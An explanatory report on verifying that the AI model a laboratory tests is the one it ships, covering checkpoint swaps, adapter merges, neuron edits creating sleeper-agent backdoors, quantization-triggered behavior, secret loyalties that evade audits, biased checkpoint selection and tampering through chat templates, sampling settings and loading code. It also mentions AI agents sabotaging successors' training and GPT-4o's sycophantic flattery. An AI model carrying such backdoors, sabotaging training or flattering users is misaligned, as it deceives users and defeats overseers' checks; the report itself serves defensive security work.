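# Substitution and editing of AI model weights between training and release, and how to confirm that the tested model is the one that ships

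## What happens to a model between the end of training and its release

Once training ends, an AI model is a set of files made up mostly of weights, the numbers learned in training that largely determine how the model behaves. A large model has billions of them. Before release, the developer's staff choose one version, test it, often compress it, convert it for the software that will run it, and copy it to the place where customers or the public can reach it. At several of these points, someone with the right access could swap the files for others or change some of the weights. If this happened after testing, the recorded test results would be for a different model from the one released.

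Security specialists treat this as a problem of integrity, the property that data are authentic and that nobody has altered them without permission. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026), a report from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, calls for AI systems free from secret or unauthorized modifications that could compromise their behavior. It says this goal gets less attention than confidentiality, which for AI mostly means preventing theft of the weights. The two goals call for somewhat different defenses, because stealing the weights requires only read access, while altering a release requires write access to the weights or control over which file the release process picks up.

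### From the last checkpoint to the server

During training, software periodically saves a copy of the model's weights, called a checkpoint. A long training run produces many checkpoints, and the last one is not automatically released. Engineers usually run the same tests on several late checkpoints and compare how well each writes code, how reliably it refuses dangerous requests and, for the most capable models, how much it would help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon. Someone with the authority to do so then clears one for release, and everything that ships should derive from that approved checkpoint.

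At this point the weights are normally in full precision, the 16-bit or 32-bit form that developers usually train and test in. At 16 bits each, 70 billion weights take up 140 gigabytes.

Some releases then go through a merge. An adapter is a small set of extra weights that a team trains on top of a finished model, for example to improve its legal drafting, without changing the original weights. The team can ship the adapter as a separate file or merge it by adding its contribution to the model's own weights. A merged release has a single set of weights, with no separate adapter to inspect.

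In many releases, engineers next quantize the model, storing each weight with fewer bits, so that many different values round to the same one. At 4 bits, the 70-billion-weight model shrinks to about 35 gigabytes and runs on much cheaper hardware. Engineers may also have to convert the files to another format, since the programs that run models do not all read the same one. They then package the weights with the tokenizer, which splits text into the units the model processes; the chat template, which lays out a conversation in the format used in training; a configuration file; and sometimes code. A careful laboratory signs the package, attaching a cryptographic mark that shows the holder of a particular key vouched for exactly these bytes.

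Finally, the developer uploads the model. An open-weight model goes to a public repository, where anyone can download the files and check them against the developer's fingerprints, if the developer has published any. A closed model goes to the company's own storage, and servers load it from there into memory to answer requests. Customers of a closed model never receive the files, so they can't make this check.

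Laboratories do these steps in different orders and repeat them for a model that stays in service. The online essay *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* notes that frontier models are never really done training, because companies release them in stages and keep updating them after deployment. Each update is another release, with the same opportunities to substitute or edit the weights.

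Once training stops, defenders can check a model's weights against an approved checkpoint. Banerjee and Aarne note that checking the weights during training is much harder, because constant updates leave no stable reference. But merging, quantization and conversion all change the bytes for legitimate reasons, so a difference between the shipped file and the approved one is not proof of tampering.

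### Four routes for altering the model

In the simplest case, someone substitutes another checkpoint for the approved one before release. The replacement may be the approved model with a little extra training that nobody reviewed, and it may be stored under the same name in the same folder.

Merging an adapter into the model can have a similar result, and the change can go unnoticed because merging is a routine step. The person doing the merge uses an adapter that the testers never saw, or a later version of the one they tested.

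A weight edit changes a model's weights by direct calculation, without a training run. According to Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026), an attacker could turn a capable agent model into a "sleeper agent" by editing fewer than ten neurons, the individual units of the network.

The remaining route is behavior that appears only after conversion. The approved file behaves well at full precision, but unwanted behavior emerges when quantization rounds the weights. Nobody has to tamper with the model after approval, because the weights were prepared earlier to produce this effect.

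Tests run before a model's weights are substituted, merged, edited or converted cannot reveal the change, because the scores apply only to the weights that were tested. In the conversion case, the testers examined the right checkpoint, but they may never have run the rounded version that the public receives.

Retesting the files that actually ship is worthwhile and would expose a clumsy swap, but it is much less effective against a backdoor. A backdoor is hidden behavior that appears only under a condition chosen by whoever planted it. In an example reported in Help Net Security's *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (2026), an agent works normally until a set date, then downloads and runs an attacker's code in the middle of an ordinary task. A tester who does not set the clock past that date would see only normal behavior.

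Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) distinguishes backdoors from malware hidden in a model's files. The malware runs when someone loads the model, and ordinary scanners are the first defense against it. A backdoor is conditional behavior in the weights, so there is no malicious program for a scanner to find. The article describes attackers planting backdoors during training, but the ten-neuron result shows that an attacker can also do it after training.

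A hidden loyalty, which most of the literature calls a "secret loyalty", is broader than a classic backdoor. It is behavior that secretly serves a particular person or organization. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, by Kwon and colleagues, calls this beneficiary the principal and gives a hostile state and an executive at an AI company as examples. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties*, Forethought's summary of that paper, explains the two scales on which Kwon and colleagues place such behavior. The first describes what sets off the behavior, from a narrow trigger that the attacker defined to the model's own continuous reading of its situation. The second describes what the model does, from a single fixed action to whatever it judges useful to the principal. A classic backdoor is at the narrow end of both scales.

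*Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) describes what it calls the first test models trained to have narrow secret loyalties, and reports that these loyalties evaded black-box audits. In a black-box audit, the auditor can send the model inputs and read its outputs but cannot look inside. Most release testing works this way, so repeating it cannot replace evidence that the shipped weights descend from the approved ones.

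### Who has the access

Engineers need access to the weights to run merges, write conversion scripts and move files. Banerjee and Aarne observe that junior researchers and engineers have hands-on access to training pipelines and weights, and that their actions are less visible than an executive's.

Executives may pose a greater risk than other insiders because they can often override security controls, can pass off unusual access as a business need, and may influence the internal review that would otherwise catch them. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* adds that they can use "helpful-only" models, versions without the usual refusals, and that they will be among the last people automation replaces. An executive may not even need to access the weight files, since the job can include choosing which candidate model ships.

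Intruders can gain access through an employee's account. *AI Integrity* opens with a fictional scenario set in 2028, in which Chinese operatives trick staff into giving up their credentials and gain lasting access to a laboratory's internal systems. They study the data filters and then poison the training data, but the same access might let them reach stored weights. Help Net Security reports that Microsoft's researchers name a compromised account, a development pipeline or a storage system as possible ways to get the access needed to edit weights.

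*AI Security Priorities* (2026) gives evidence that outsiders get in, describing people who obtained IT jobs with stolen identities and AI-generated pictures. It also cites the conviction of a former Google engineer for stealing thousands of pages of AI trade secrets for China's benefit. The engineer's case shows that laboratories have insiders worth fearing, but it involved taking information out, so it is little evidence of how many insiders could alter a release.

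Some accounts also count AI agents working inside the laboratory as possible attackers. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) lists a model sabotaging the training of its successors among the covert actions that developers should consider. Banerjee and Aarne also list misaligned agents, AI systems that acquired goals in training that their developers did not intend. They thought the models of the time probably lacked the intelligence, independence and situational awareness for such an attack, but expected that to change soon. An agent with permission to write code in a release pipeline effectively has an engineer's access.

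Across all attacks on integrity, Banerjee and Aarne rate states as the most likely attackers and insiders as moderately likely. These categories overlap when a foreign intelligence service recruits an employee. They give terrorist groups a moderate chance of trying but see them as limited to crude poisoning of public data, which would not involve the release process. They mostly set aside ordinary criminals because stealing weights or extorting a ransom pays better.

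### How serious the risk is

*AI Integrity* puts poisoned training data first. Anyone can plant text on the public internet and hope that a laboratory collects it. Banerjee and Aarne cite research by Anthropic in which 250 malicious documents were enough to backdoor models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters. The attacker cannot control whether the text survives filtering, so Banerjee and Aarne call the method "spray and pray". Poisoning the later, mostly private training data usually takes an insider, who can study the filters and write text that gets past them.

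Direct tampering with weights ranks lower because, they argue, it is easy to detect. In their examples, setting weights to zero leaves visible zeros, and adding random noise sharply raises the loss. Developers log this measure of prediction error with each checkpoint, so the damaged copy stands out from neighboring checkpoints.

The argument holds for those two examples but not for much else, because both are crude methods that degrade the whole model. Someone planting a backdoor wants the model to keep working, and Microsoft's edited agent behaved normally in standard safety evaluations. A jump in the loss is therefore not a reliable warning sign of a backdoor.

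Banerjee and Aarne also make an exception for model swap attacks, in which an adversary replaces the legitimate model with a poisoned one they trained separately. Against these attacks, they recommend checksums (short fingerprints that change if any bit of a file does), signed checkpoints, and a check of the weights' origin at every stage of development. They also want more than one person to authorize a deployment, and someone independent to confirm that the deployed model matches the approved checkpoint.

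Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026), a rough research note, sorts AI companies by their security. In the worst of its three cases, "Plan C", a company audits the model it trained but does not reliably stop anyone from swapping the deployed one. The author suspects that frontier companies are in this position now. If so, the easiest way to create a secretly loyal AI is probably to skip data poisoning and deploy an openly fine-tuned, unaudited model in place of the audited one. The author would still spend only about 5% of additional research effort on Plan C, because it is purely an information security problem that no machine-learning technique can fix.

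The Forethought note offers no evidence for its suspicion about current practice, and laboratories publish little that would settle it. Its disagreement with IAPS is narrower than it looks, because Banerjee and Aarne rank attacks largely by how hard they are to detect, while the note focuses on how easy they are to carry out. A swap is easy to detect if a company regularly compares the weights on its servers with the approved ones, and easy to carry out if the company never does.

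RAND's *Model Manipulation* entry groups these attacks into one threat, in which an attacker "alters, replaces, or steals a pretrained model" and embeds malicious functionality in the weights, the architecture, the configuration or the environment in which the model runs. It lists four ways an attack can happen: compromised supply-chain components; insiders with access to development or deployment; unauthorized access through stolen credentials, misconfiguration or weak isolation; and tampering with the processes that build, package or serialize a model (write it out to files). RAND rates the difficulty "Moderate" and the consequences "High".

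That description is broader than IAPS's and more useful for a release, because it includes packaging and configuration, where a change can alter behavior without changing any weights. RAND bases its "Moderate" rating on the growth of open-source model repositories and on weak controls over where models come from, conditions that most directly affect organizations that download models. The rating does not measure how hard it would be to alter a release inside a frontier laboratory.

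One web search and one news search found no report of a covert swap at a frontier laboratory. These searches would find a reported scandal but could miss an obscure disclosure. The closest case on record involved training data rather than a swap. According to Banerjee and Aarne, in 2025 a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator, without needing access to DeepSeek's files, planted text in public code repositories that the company used to train its R1 model, and the text later let users get past the model's guardrails. Microsoft says it has seen no attacker use its weight-editing technique. In ITPro's *Microsoft says small tweaks to model weights could create AI ‘sleeper agents’*, Kevin Kirkwood, the security chief of the firm Exabeam, says the research warrants preparation but that the "framing gets ahead of the evidence". He is right on the public record, but that record would look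 the same if a swap had happened at a company that never compared its deployed weights with the ones it approved.

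## Choosing among near-equivalent checkpoints

Whoever decides which checkpoint ships can influence the released model's behavior without altering a file. Laboratories often end training with several versions good enough to release. If these score about the same on every test but differ in a way no test measures, the person deciding can pick the one whose unmeasured behavior they prefer. Later integrity checks will find nothing wrong, because the shipped files are the approved ones.

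The candidates differ partly because teams repeat a training run with a new seed, the number that fixes random choices such as the order of the examples. This changes the model slightly. Teams also try different mixtures of training data. In reinforcement learning, where software scores the model's responses and adjusts the weights to favor the high-scoring ones, they vary how much each scoring signal counts.

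Developers also have to choose a stopping point. Chang, Zhang and Wu (2026), in *From Checkpoint Variation to Selection Gains in Supervised Fine-Tuning*, studied training runs that saved a checkpoint every 25 steps, leaving 10 to 31 candidates per run. The best checkpoint in a run typically beat the worst by 3.5 percentage points of accuracy. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, say it is very common in the industry to choose among several final candidates, which perform similarly overall but are each better at some tasks.

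Candidate checkpoints are near-equivalent when their test scores differ by no more than measurement noise. On a 500-question test, a model that gets 80% right has a standard error of about 1.8 points, so two candidates a couple of points apart may be equally good. Someone then has to use judgment to choose between them.

### How far a choice can move the model

Suppose a laboratory has 20 near-equivalent candidates. A test prompts each one many times to recommend one of two companies' competing products, and the slant score is the percentage of answers that favor the first company. The scores are normally distributed with a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 2 points, and they are uncorrelated with benchmark scores. Choosing a candidate without regard to slant gives an average score of 50. Someone who wants to help the first company picks the candidate with the highest slant score.

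The highest of N independent draws from a normal distribution lies, on average, a known distance above the mean, and that distance grows slowly as N rises.

| Candidates | Average distance of the most extreme one from the mean | Shift in the slant score | Information in the choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.85 standard deviations | 1.7 points | 1.6 bits |
| 5 | 1.16 | 2.3 points | 2.3 bits |
| 10 | 1.54 | 3.1 points | 3.3 bits |
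| 20 | 1.87 | 3.7 points | 4.3 bits |
| 100 | 2.51 | 5.0 points | 6.6 bits |

With 20 candidates, the chosen model favors the company in about 53.7% of its answers. Over 100 million such answers, that comes to 3.7 million extra recommendations. On average, the choice doesn't lower benchmark scores, because they are unrelated to slant. Training 100 candidates instead of 20 would raise the share of answers favoring the company by only 1.3 percentage points.

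The person choosing also has to measure each candidate's slant, and that measurement is noisy. With 1,000 questions per candidate, the standard error is about 1.6 points, nearly as large as the real spread between candidates, so the candidate that looks most slanted may not be. This noise lowers the expected shift from 3.7 points to about 2.9. With 10,000 questions per candidate, the expected shift is about 3.6 points.

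An experiment on political opinions supports the assumption that slant need not show up in benchmarks. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained models on survey answers from two groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, and varied one group's share from 0% to 100% in ten-point steps. Scores on eight general benchmarks showed no systematic relationship to the mixture. In one set of Llama models, scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, averaged 61.7% across the eleven mixtures, with a standard deviation of 1.4 points. Most of the models scored lower on MMLU than they had before this training, but the size of the drop did not indicate which group the model favored.

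### What a choice cannot do

Selection can only use variation that already exists among the candidates. Picking one of 20 candidates conveys log₂ 20, or about 4.3 bits, and can raise the chance of any particular property at most twentyfold. If a training run had a one-in-a-billion chance of accidentally producing a model that leaks data when it reads a certain phrase, the chance that at least one of 20 runs did so would be at most one in 50 million.

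A planted trigger needs far more information than that. Naming one date in the next ten years takes about 12 bits, not counting the information needed to specify what the model should do on that date. A phrase of four random words from a 50,000-word vocabulary takes about 62 bits. Selection therefore cannot produce the date-triggered backdoor described in the previous section, but it can produce a mild general slant.

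The limit is looser for a model that stays in service, because the laboratory chooses a checkpoint again at each update. OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o in its first year in ChatGPT. If each update starts from the previous version and the slant carries over, the shifts add up. Liu and colleagues found that whether a preference carries over depends on the training method. A second round of supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates example answers, removed an existing political preference when the examples were roughly balanced. Direct preference optimization, which trains the model to rank a chosen answer above a rejected one, left models close to their earlier preference with balanced data. Models trained on the outputs of a slanted model also picked up its preferences, even when the training text had no explicit opinion questions.

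Checkpoints with equal scores may still behave differently after the next update. *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) compared six branches of one model that differed only in the last 500 million tokens (pieces of text) of pretraining, the first phase of training, in which a model learns from a large body of text. After identical fine-tuning, the branches scored within about one point of each other on instruction following, refusal and capability. After further identical training, they ended up very different.

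The bit count also assumes that chance produced the differences between candidates. Someone who influences the data mixtures or reward settings can create the variation they later select from. Liu and colleagues trained eleven Llama models on different mixtures. On questions the training covered, the share of answers siding with Democrats, among those that matched either party's majority, ranged from 0% to 99%. The shift was smaller on other questions. A deliberately skewed mixture is a form of data poisoning, but in the records it would look like an ordinary experiment. Reviewers therefore need to know who chose the experiments as well as who selected the checkpoint.

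### How much real candidates differ

The example above assumed a standard deviation of 2 points. Published measurements suggest this is reasonable for some behaviors and too high or too low for others.

*Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) compared five fine-tuned models per setting that differed only in their seed. In the most extreme case, a small Llama model's harmfulness score ranged from 0.73 to 0.82, a spread of 0.09, or 9 points. The range of five normal draws averages about 2.3 standard deviations, so this spread implies a standard deviation of about 4 points. Typical settings varied less, so 2 points is a plausible standard deviation for them.

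Some traits barely vary within a set of runs, while others vary widely. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) covers three runs of a 35-billion-parameter model fine-tuned to reason in Greek. All three runs reasoned in Greek every time, and the average length of their reasoning stayed between 132 and 152 words. But the rate of a failure the paper calls "fallback" ranged from 3% to 41%, and accuracy differed more between seeds than it did with any change in data or method that the researchers tried.

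Larger models also vary between training seeds. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) reports results for models trained on insecure code, which can make a model behave badly in unrelated ways. DeepSeek-V3.1, which has 671 billion parameters, lost 3.06 points of alignment with one seed and 4.42 with another. Llama-3.1-70B lost 0.99 and 2.06. These results provide little evidence about the finalists for an ordinary release, because the models were all trained on deliberately harmful data and two seeds are too few to estimate a spread.

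In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) give evidence that finalists closely resemble each other. They built 150 models with one billion parameters each from 25 pretraining data recipes, using three pretraining seeds and two seeds for the later safety training. They recorded how often each model failed to refuse 3,212 jailbreak prompts, which wrap a harmful request in text meant to get past a model's safeguards. Two models that shared a pretraining run but had different safety-training seeds were vulnerable to almost the same prompts, with a correlation of 0.984. The correlation fell to 0.811 when the pretraining seeds also differed.

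The later seed affected the overall failure rate more than it affected which attacks worked. It accounted for 19% of the variance in that rate between models, compared with 32% for the pretraining run and 49% for the data recipe. A laboratory's finalists usually share a pretraining run, since that is the most expensive stage, so someone choosing among them can do little about which attacks work but may have some influence over how often they succeed.

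Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, found much the same for 32 cognitive biases, such as being swayed by how a question is framed. The overall pattern came mainly from pretraining, but some individual biases were near zero with one fine-tuning seed and much stronger with another.

Choosing a checkpoint dishonestly would also take work that leaves a trace. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds on Fine-Tuning* (2025) compared five seeds on standard language tasks, and none was consistently better. If the same is true of slant, nobody can pick a favorable seed in advance. A dishonest chooser would have to train the candidates and measure them, and the logs may contain an odd test run on every finalist. None of these studies measured commercial or political slant among the finalists at a frontier laboratory, which is the number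 this risk depends on most.

### Selection in practice: GPT-4o and Chatbot Arena

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it flattered users. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation, describes how the company chose it. Engineers built many versions with slightly different recipes and narrowed them to a handful with the highest intelligence and safety scores. They then ran an A/B test, giving these versions to different groups of users. Four employees said that users preferred a version called HH internally and were more likely to come back to it daily.

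Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, thought HH felt off because it was too eager to keep conversations going and to validate users with over-the-top language. Staff created a Slack channel to discuss the problem. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives a similar account of the decision to launch. The offline evaluations and A/B test looked good, but some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off. No test in the deployment process measured sycophancy, the tendency to please users at the expense of honesty. OpenAI launched the update and later called this "the wrong call".

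OpenAI completed the rollout on Friday, April 25. Late on Sunday it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation, to limit the damage. The full rollback began on Monday and took about 24 hours. OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes, each beneficial-looking alone, had combined to cause the problem. One was a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

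In this case the slant was probably correlated with the score used to choose. Under the earlier assumptions, picking the highest scorer shifts the slant by the amount in the table multiplied by that correlation. With 20 candidates and a correlation of 0.5, the model would move 1.9 points toward flattery without anyone intending it. OpenAI went back to a late-March version, GG, which its chief executive, Sam Altman, had also counted among the updates that were too sycophantic. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the company did not want to lose GG's gains in math, science and coding.

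Users noticed HH's flattery almost immediately because it appeared in ordinary conversations. No single user would notice a 3.7-point slant in product recommendations, so public complaints would be a poor safeguard against it.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* illustrates how many candidates a company can have. It covers Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. By Singh and colleagues' count, Meta tested 27 private variants on the main leaderboard between January and March 2025, before the release of Llama 4, and Google tested 10. Meta's total was 43 with Arena's vision leaderboard included. Companies could publish the best score and withhold the rest. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, as they disclose, and Cohere competes on the same leaderboard.

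Their simulation of the advantage is hard to rely on. One passage gives a gain of about 100 points for 10 variants and another gives about 50 for 20, but adding variants cannot lower the expected best score. Their test on the real site is more informative. Two identical copies of one Cohere model scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Two finalists for another Cohere model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them. The gap between the identical copies is due to chance, so picking the higher score would improve the model's ranking without changing its behavior. Someone choosing a checkpoint for its slant needs candidates that behave differently.

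Both cases show that developers have many versions to choose from and considerable freedom in choosing, though neither was a covert attempt to ship a biased model. OpenAI's staff argued about HH openly inside the company, and Arena's operators permitted private testing, though Singh and colleagues say the policy was unstated and only some companies seemed to know of it. The leaderboard version may not be the one that ships, as the dispute over Meta's Llama 4 Maverick showed.

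### Ways to constrain the choice

The easiest safeguard is a written selection rule that the laboratory adopts before anyone sees the candidates' scores, such as "ship the last checkpoint that passes every safety threshold". Chang, Zhang and Wu found that such a rule may reduce quality only slightly. On math, the checkpoint with the best accuracy on held-out questions scored an average of 0.01 points higher than the last one (95% confidence interval −0.33 to +0.35). The checkpoint with the lowest prediction error scored 0.70 points lower than the last one. These results come from small supervised fine-tuning runs on models of up to 14 billion parameters.

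Always choosing the last checkpoint could sacrifice more quality in reinforcement learning. *Uncertainty-Guided Checkpoint Selection for Reinforcement Finetuning of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that checkpoint quality can vary drastically in this kind of training. It proposes a selection rule that uses reward and uncertainty data already in the training logs, so a laboratory could also fix that rule in advance without running extra tests.

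A written rule does not help if someone can repeat the training until the rule picks the model they want, so it must also set the number of runs. A rule can also be too rigid, since one that shipped the A/B test winner would have shipped HH. After the rollback, OpenAI committed to blocking launches over behavioral problems, even if the only evidence is testers' impressions. But a person with unlimited vetoes can reject candidates until only their favorite remains. A single veto limits them to choosing between at most two candidates, which in the earlier example shifts the slant by about 1.1 points on average. Requiring written reasons for each veto would make abuse easier to spot.

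Instead of using a fixed rule, a laboratory can choose at random among the candidates within an agreed tolerance. This removes the chooser's influence, so the expected shift is zero, although the draw still has a 1-in-20 chance of picking the most slanted of 20 candidates. The laboratory may give up the top scorer, but that model's lead was by definition within the noise. The random number must come from a source nobody inside the laboratory controls, such as a public lottery held after an outsider has received a numbered list of the finalists. Otherwise someone could repeat the draw or reorder the list. Random selection does not help if every candidate leans the same way.

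Behavioral tests on all the finalists can reveal a slanted pool if the testers know what to look for. In the product example, distinguishing two models that differ by 3.7 points takes roughly 2,800 independent answers from each, assuming an 80% chance of detection and the usual 5% significance threshold. Testing 20 finalists would take about 56,000 answers, which is a modest amount of computing. Designing the right test is harder. Anthropic had built an evaluation for sycophancy in 2022, but three years later OpenAI had none in its deployment process.

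A laboratory that tests every finalist should set its selection rule first, because a dishonest chooser could use the scores to rig the choice. The winner's scores will also be inflated, because the laboratory chose it partly because of lucky results. Retesting the winner on fresh questions corrects for that.

Keeping a record of the rejected candidates lets someone question the choice later. Twenty checkpoints of a 70-billion-weight model take up 2.8 terabytes at 16 bits per weight, which is cheap to store, but each copy is another set of weights to protect from theft. Singh and colleagues recommend something similar for Arena. They want every score published permanently, including those of private variants, and a public limit on private testing, such as three variants at a time per company. By the table above, the best of three is expected to score 0.85 standard deviations above the mean,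 compared with about 2 for the best of 27. A company could still test three more the following week, so a limit on the total would be stronger.

A single release cannot prove that someone chose dishonestly, because one of the 20 candidates has to be the most slanted and an honest choice will sometimes land on it. If an auditor names a slant in advance, an honest developer would ship the most extreme of 20 candidates in that direction three releases in a row only 1 time in 8,000. An auditor who instead searches 100 possible slants after the fact should expect the shipped model to be the most extreme candidate on about five of them, even if the choice was honest.

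## Listing every file that ships, including the tokenizer, chat template and configuration

A laboratory can choose its checkpoint fairly, ship exactly those weights and still release a model that behaves differently from the one it tested, because the model's behavior also depends on the other files in the release. Most of these are small text files that anyone with write access can change in an ordinary editor, and comparing the weight files would not reveal such a change.

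### The tokenizer

A language model works on numbers, so the tokenizer replaces each token (a word, part of a word or punctuation mark) with its number from a fixed list, the vocabulary. It also converts the numbers the model produces back into text. The weights are trained with one particular vocabulary. If the shipped vocabulary gave a word a different number, the model would receive some other word in its place.

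The rules for splitting text matter too. Two tokenizers can share a vocabulary but split a long number, a run of spaces or an emoji differently, and the model may then get a sequence unlike those it was trained on. This problem comes up in routine conversions for llama.cpp, a program that runs models on ordinary computers. It has its own code for splitting text, so its developers need to know which rules each model uses. According to *convert_hf_to_gguf_update.py*, a script for llama.cpp contributors, the converted file's header records which rules the model uses so that the program can apply them.

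### The chat template

A chat model, like any other language model, continues a sequence of tokens. The chat template is a small program that turns a conversation into that sequence, adding markers that separate the user's words from the model's. Developers write most templates in Jinja, a templating language with conditions and loops. As Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026) note in *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates*, the template runs on every request, before the model processes anything the user typed.

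The table shows how the chat templates of two models, Mistral-7B-Instruct and Zephyr-7B, would render a conversation in which a user asks for the capital of France, the model answers "Paris", and the user then asks about Spain. Both models come from the same base model. The formats follow Hugging Face's guide *Chat templates*.

| Position in the string | Mistral-7B-Instruct | Zephyr-7B |
|---|---|---|
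| Very beginning | Start-of-text marker | Nothing |
| Before each question | Marker that opens an instruction | User label |
| After each question | Marker that closes the instruction | End-of-text marker |
| Before "Paris" | Nothing | Assistant label |
| After "Paris" | End-of-text marker | End-of-text marker |
| Where the model begins its new answer | Nothing further | Assistant label |
| Markers in total | 6 | 7 |

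The user typed the same words in both cases and sees none of the markers, but the end-of-text marker appears once in the Mistral string and three times in the Zephyr string. A model trained on the Mistral format but given the Zephyr format would receive unfamiliar labels, and end markers in places where they never appeared during training. Hugging Face warns that the wrong markers make these models perform "drastically worse".

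Smaller mistakes in formatting the prompt also do damage. If the prompt lacks the final assistant label, a model like Zephyr may continue the user's question instead of answering it. If the software adds a start marker to a string that already has one, the duplicate can hurt performance.

vLLM, an open-source program for serving models, provides a real example. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* describes an engineer's attempt to reproduce the results of Kimi K2, a model by the Chinese company Moonshot AI, on a benchmark of 4,000 requests. The benchmark counts successful tool calls, in which the model correctly asks for a program such as a search engine to run. Moonshot's own service made 1,286 successful calls. The public files running on vLLM made 218.

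The engineer found three faults. As a security precaution, vLLM passed the template only those settings that its code declared by name, so it dropped the one that adds the assistant label. The template turned empty messages into a stray fragment of code. vLLM also rejected some valid calls because their identifiers were in a slightly different format. After Moonshot corrected the template and the tokenizer's configuration, the count rose to 971 according to one passage of the article and 1,007 according to another.

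Part of the remaining gap came from components that exist only on Moonshot's servers. One, which Moonshot calls the "Enforcer", prevents the model from calling tools that were not included in the request. Another rewrites old identifiers into the expected format. Anyone who tests a model through its maker's service may therefore be testing the release files plus software that does not ship.

Fogel and colleagues showed that an attacker can also alter a template to change a model's behavior on chosen inputs while leaving it normal on others. Many people run models in GGUF, a single-file format for compressed models that holds the template together with the weights. Fogel and colleagues counted more than 1.8 million GGUF files on Hugging Face in April 2026, spread over about 180,000 repositories and containing 3,130 distinct templates. Developers usually publish only full-precision weights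 and volunteers make many of the GGUF versions, so a stranger has often handled the template before it reaches the user.

Fogel and colleagues counted templates whether or not they had been tampered with, and many of the 3,130 are probably honest corrections like the ones Moonshot made. The count suggests that a review would be manageable. Each template appears in about 575 files on average, so a platform would have to read 3,130 short programs rather than 1.8 million files. At 15 minutes each, that would take one person about 780 hours, less than half a working year.

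### Configuration files

Configuration files describe the model's structure and set the defaults for running it. One setting names the token that ends a reply. FriendliAI (2025), a company that hosts models, lists a missing end token among common publishing mistakes and warns that it can cause endless or malformed output.

Other settings control sampling, the way the software picks each token from the model's predictions. The model gives every candidate token a score, z, and the software picks a token with probability proportional to e^(z/T), where T is the temperature. Raising T makes unlikely tokens more likely. Top-p limits the choice to the most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to a chosen total.

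Sampling defaults can change the result of a safety test. Suppose that, at a temperature of 1, a model asked for something dangerous has a 99% chance of starting with a token that leads to a refusal and a 1% chance of starting with one that leads to compliance. With top-p at 0.95, the software discards the second token and the model always refuses. With top-p at 1, it complies 1% of the time. Raising the temperature to 1.5 as well increases that to about 4.5%. If a laboratory tested with the first settings and shipped the last, its tests would miss this compliance even though the weights had not changed.

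Wrong settings are common. Moonshot AI's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* reports that sampling mistakes explained a significant portion of the odd benchmark scores users had reported for the K2 Thinking model. The company then enforced a temperature of 1.0 and a top-p of 0.95 in the thinking mode of its own service. People who download the weights can still choose other values, so the settings in the files are only defaults. A test report should state which settings the testers used.

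### Code that runs on loading

Some models use designs that standard software does not support, so their developers include Python code with the weights. This code runs on the user's machine when the software loads the model, if the user has turned on a setting such as trust_remote_code. *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution* (Siddiq, Romel et al., 2026) found such code in 36,697 of 2,107,935 repositories on Hugging Face (1.7%). The share was 3.2% on OpenCSG and 4.7% on ModelScope, two other hosting platforms. A file that looks like plain configuration may also be a program, as in DeepSeek-R1's repository, which includes a configuration file written in Python.

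This code has the same permissions as any other program the user starts, so it can do far more than alter the model's answers. Siddiq and colleagues found from forum posts and bug reports that many developers believe the setting only allows the software to load metadata.

One study ran several code checkers on the files that could execute during loading. On Hugging Face, 78% of the findings from one checker, Bandit, were harmless uses of a debugging statement. Bandit also reported 3,803 unsafe downloads from Hugging Face. Such downloads matter for a release because a program that fetches more files while loading makes any list of the release files incomplete. The study did not find clear evidence of malicious payloads.

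Older weight files can also contain code. A file in Python's pickle format can run commands when a program opens it, so Hugging Face recommends the safer safetensors format.

### How to check each file

The reviewer first lists every file in the release and compares the list with the approved one, treating any extra file as a finding. A signed manifest that covers every file, not only the weights, automates this comparison. The chat template needs particular care because it can be in several places. Older Hugging Face documentation, *Templates for Chat Models*, describes saving it in the tokenizer's configuration file, while FriendliAI recommends a separate file, and GGUF keeps it in the same file as the weights. A repository may hold two copies that differ, so the reviewer must find out which one the serving software loads.

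Each text file should then match its approved version exactly, because even an added space can change the tokens. Fogel and colleagues published a tool that extracts the templates from two GGUF files, compares their digests and, if they differ, shows the changed lines. They consider this impractical across a whole platform, because many organizations customize templates for good reasons and each change would raise an alarm. This is much less of a problem for a single release, because the laboratory knows which template it approved and can approve a custom one if needed. A downloader depends more on the publisher, because the comparison is only as reliable as the reference copy.

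If conversion has rewritten a file, or the serving software has its own version of the template, exact comparison no longer works, but a reviewer can render a fixed set of conversations with both versions and compare the results. The set should include system prompts, long exchanges, tool calls and empty messages, since an empty message exposed one of the faults in Kimi K2. The reviewer should compare the sequences of token numbers, which the vLLM project calls the "ultimate ground truth", rather than the text, because two strings that look alike can become different tokens.

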